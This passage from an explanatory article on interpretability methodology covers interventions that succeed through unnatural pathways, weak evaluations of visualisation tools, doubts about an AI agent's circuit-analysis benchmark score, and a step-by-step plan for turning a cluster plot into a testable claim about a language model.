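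The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original figures. Anyone who counted changed answers on new examples would have rejected the MLP direction and kept the residual stream direction.

### Right answers by the wrong route

The small network is an extreme case of a common problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that standard interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the divergence doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

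To find out when this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The planted pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching them off after an intervention shows whether its success depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

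Trained interventions readily found the planted pathways. Excluding the type that was hardest to detect, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on these pathways. DAS rewards any intervention that changes the output, whether or not it uses the model's usual route.

On the pronoun task, the usual measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at catching these cases, because the interventions that took the wrong route tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A better check holds each neuron in later layers within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal range, but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

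In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one version of DAS on subject–verb agreement, but Liu and Chen had barred that version from using the direction known to carry the signal, which practically forces it to use another route. By this check, most ordinary interventions on these models therefore seem to work for the right reason. Trained interventions deserve more suspicion than simple swaps of activations from real text.

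### How well people read the displays

Even an accurate visualisation is useful only if people read it correctly, and few studies have tested whether they do. Borowski and colleagues tested this for images that activate parts of a vision network, and Draganov and Dohn tested it for t-SNE plots.

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers that present interactive visualisation tools for machine learning:

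| Evidence in the paper | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Case study in which the tool leads to an insight | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| Effect of an insight on the model or its training | 19 |
| Measured performance of users | 8 |

A case study can show that a tool helped at least once, but not that people do better with it than without it. The papers rarely report how many attempts it took to find a good example. In several papers, the experts who had advised on the design also judged the result. Sixteen papers used t-SNE, which can show groups that don't exist. The review covers work up to 2022, mostly on image classifiers and other older models, so the proportions may differ for newer tools.

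*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that shows heat maps, PCA plots and circuit graphs for a model with 7 billion parameters. A second model receives each display as input and writes an explanation of it. To test comprehension, the study had eighteen computer science students use the site and answer three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

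Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations help beginners catch up. But the scores are so close to the maximum that a gap between beginners and experienced readers could hardly have shown up, and 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate link between experience and comprehension. Measuring how much the explanations contribute would require comparing readers who see them with readers who see only the displays.

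The site also checks its own explanations by splitting them into statements and comparing these with the data behind the display. It confirmed 98% of statements about whole circuits and 96% about a prompt's place in the PCA plot, but only 87% about one type of heat map. The check tests only whether the text matches the display, so an explanation of the coloured grid from the random BERT could score 100%.

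### AI systems as readers

Haklay and colleagues gave an AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts. The agent designed its own experiments, using the logit lens, attention maps and activation patching, and described what each component does. Another model compared its descriptions with those that human researchers had published for six circuits. The agent appeared competitive with the humans.

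Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust this result. The agent's underlying model seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human answers were doubtful, like the name of the previous-token head, so the agent could lose points for a correct answer. A simpler system that wrote its descriptions in one go from a fixed set of results scored about as well as the agent, which averaged 14 tool calls per component. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the score couldn't detect what they added.

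As a partial remedy, they propose a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. The test checks whether the agent has grouped components correctly, but it can't confirm every detail of a description.

Feature labels have a related problem, because one language model often writes them and another grades them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a self-referential loop. Their tool collects explanations from three models and scores from three measures, and uses agreement as a sign of reliability. It also helps users separate faults in a feature, such as an arbitrary split of one concept between two features, from faults in its explanation, such as overlooking a shared spelling pattern.

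Kim and colleagues tried the tool on 16,384 features with three experts. Nobody can read that many pages, so people label a small selection and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. Agreement between models helps to find suspicious cases, but it is weak evidence that a label is correct. Models trained on similar text may share a mistaken association, and the grading measures also rely on language models. A person's judgement of the example texts, or an intervention, is at least partly independent of the language models' judgements.

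### From a cluster plot to a claim that can fail

Suppose a researcher uses UMAP to plot a language model's activations for 400 questions. At layer 12 the points form two clusters, and one contains mostly questions with a false premise, such as when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. (Einstein won only one.) The model often corrects the premise, although nobody trained it to. The plot suggests that the model recognises the false premise before it starts to answer and uses this to decide how to respond. With invented numbers, the researcher could test the idea as follows:

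1. Write down what led to the plot, for example 24 layers and five ways of colouring the points, or 120 plots. From now on, the 400 questions don't count as evidence.
2. Replace the plot with a measurement. At layer 12 and the last token, subtract the average activation for ordinary questions from the average for false-premise questions. The score of a new question is the dot product of its activation with this direction. UMAP is no longer involved, so its settings can't affect the result.
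3. Write new questions in sets of four, so that single words don't give away the answer. One set asks when Marie Curie and Einstein each won a second Nobel Prize, and when each of them moved to Princeton. Curie did win two prizes, and Einstein did move to Princeton. Each name and each event therefore appears once in a true question and once in a false one.
4. Fix the prediction. Within pairs of questions about the same event, the false one should score higher at least 75% of the time. A score that only adds up contributions from names and events would be right in exactly half of the pairs, because a name that raises the score in one pair raises it wrongly in the other.
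5. Repeat the measurement on 100 copies of the model with random layers and the original token vectors. If the trained model beats them all, p is about 0.01.
6. Exchange the scores of the true and false questions in each pair by changing their activations along the direction, and leave the rest unchanged. The model should now object to more of the true questions and accept more of the false ones. Make equally large changes along random directions for comparison. Somebody who doesn't know which run produced an answer should count the objections.
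7. If the exchange has no effect, repeat it at several layers at once, in case another pathway compensates. If it works, hold later neurons within their normal range and check that the effect remains.

The claim that the researcher can make depends on where the idea fails:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The score fails on the new questions | The clusters were specific to the first 400 questions |
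| Random copies do as well | The difference doesn't depend on what the layers learned |
| The score works, but exchanging it has no effect | The activations distinguish false premises, but the model may not use this direction |
| The exchange works and random directions don't | The model uses this direction when it decides whether to object |

Even the last result would apply only to one model and to short questions about famous people. A broader claim could still turn out to be wrong when tested on new questions, such as ones about companies or chemical elements.
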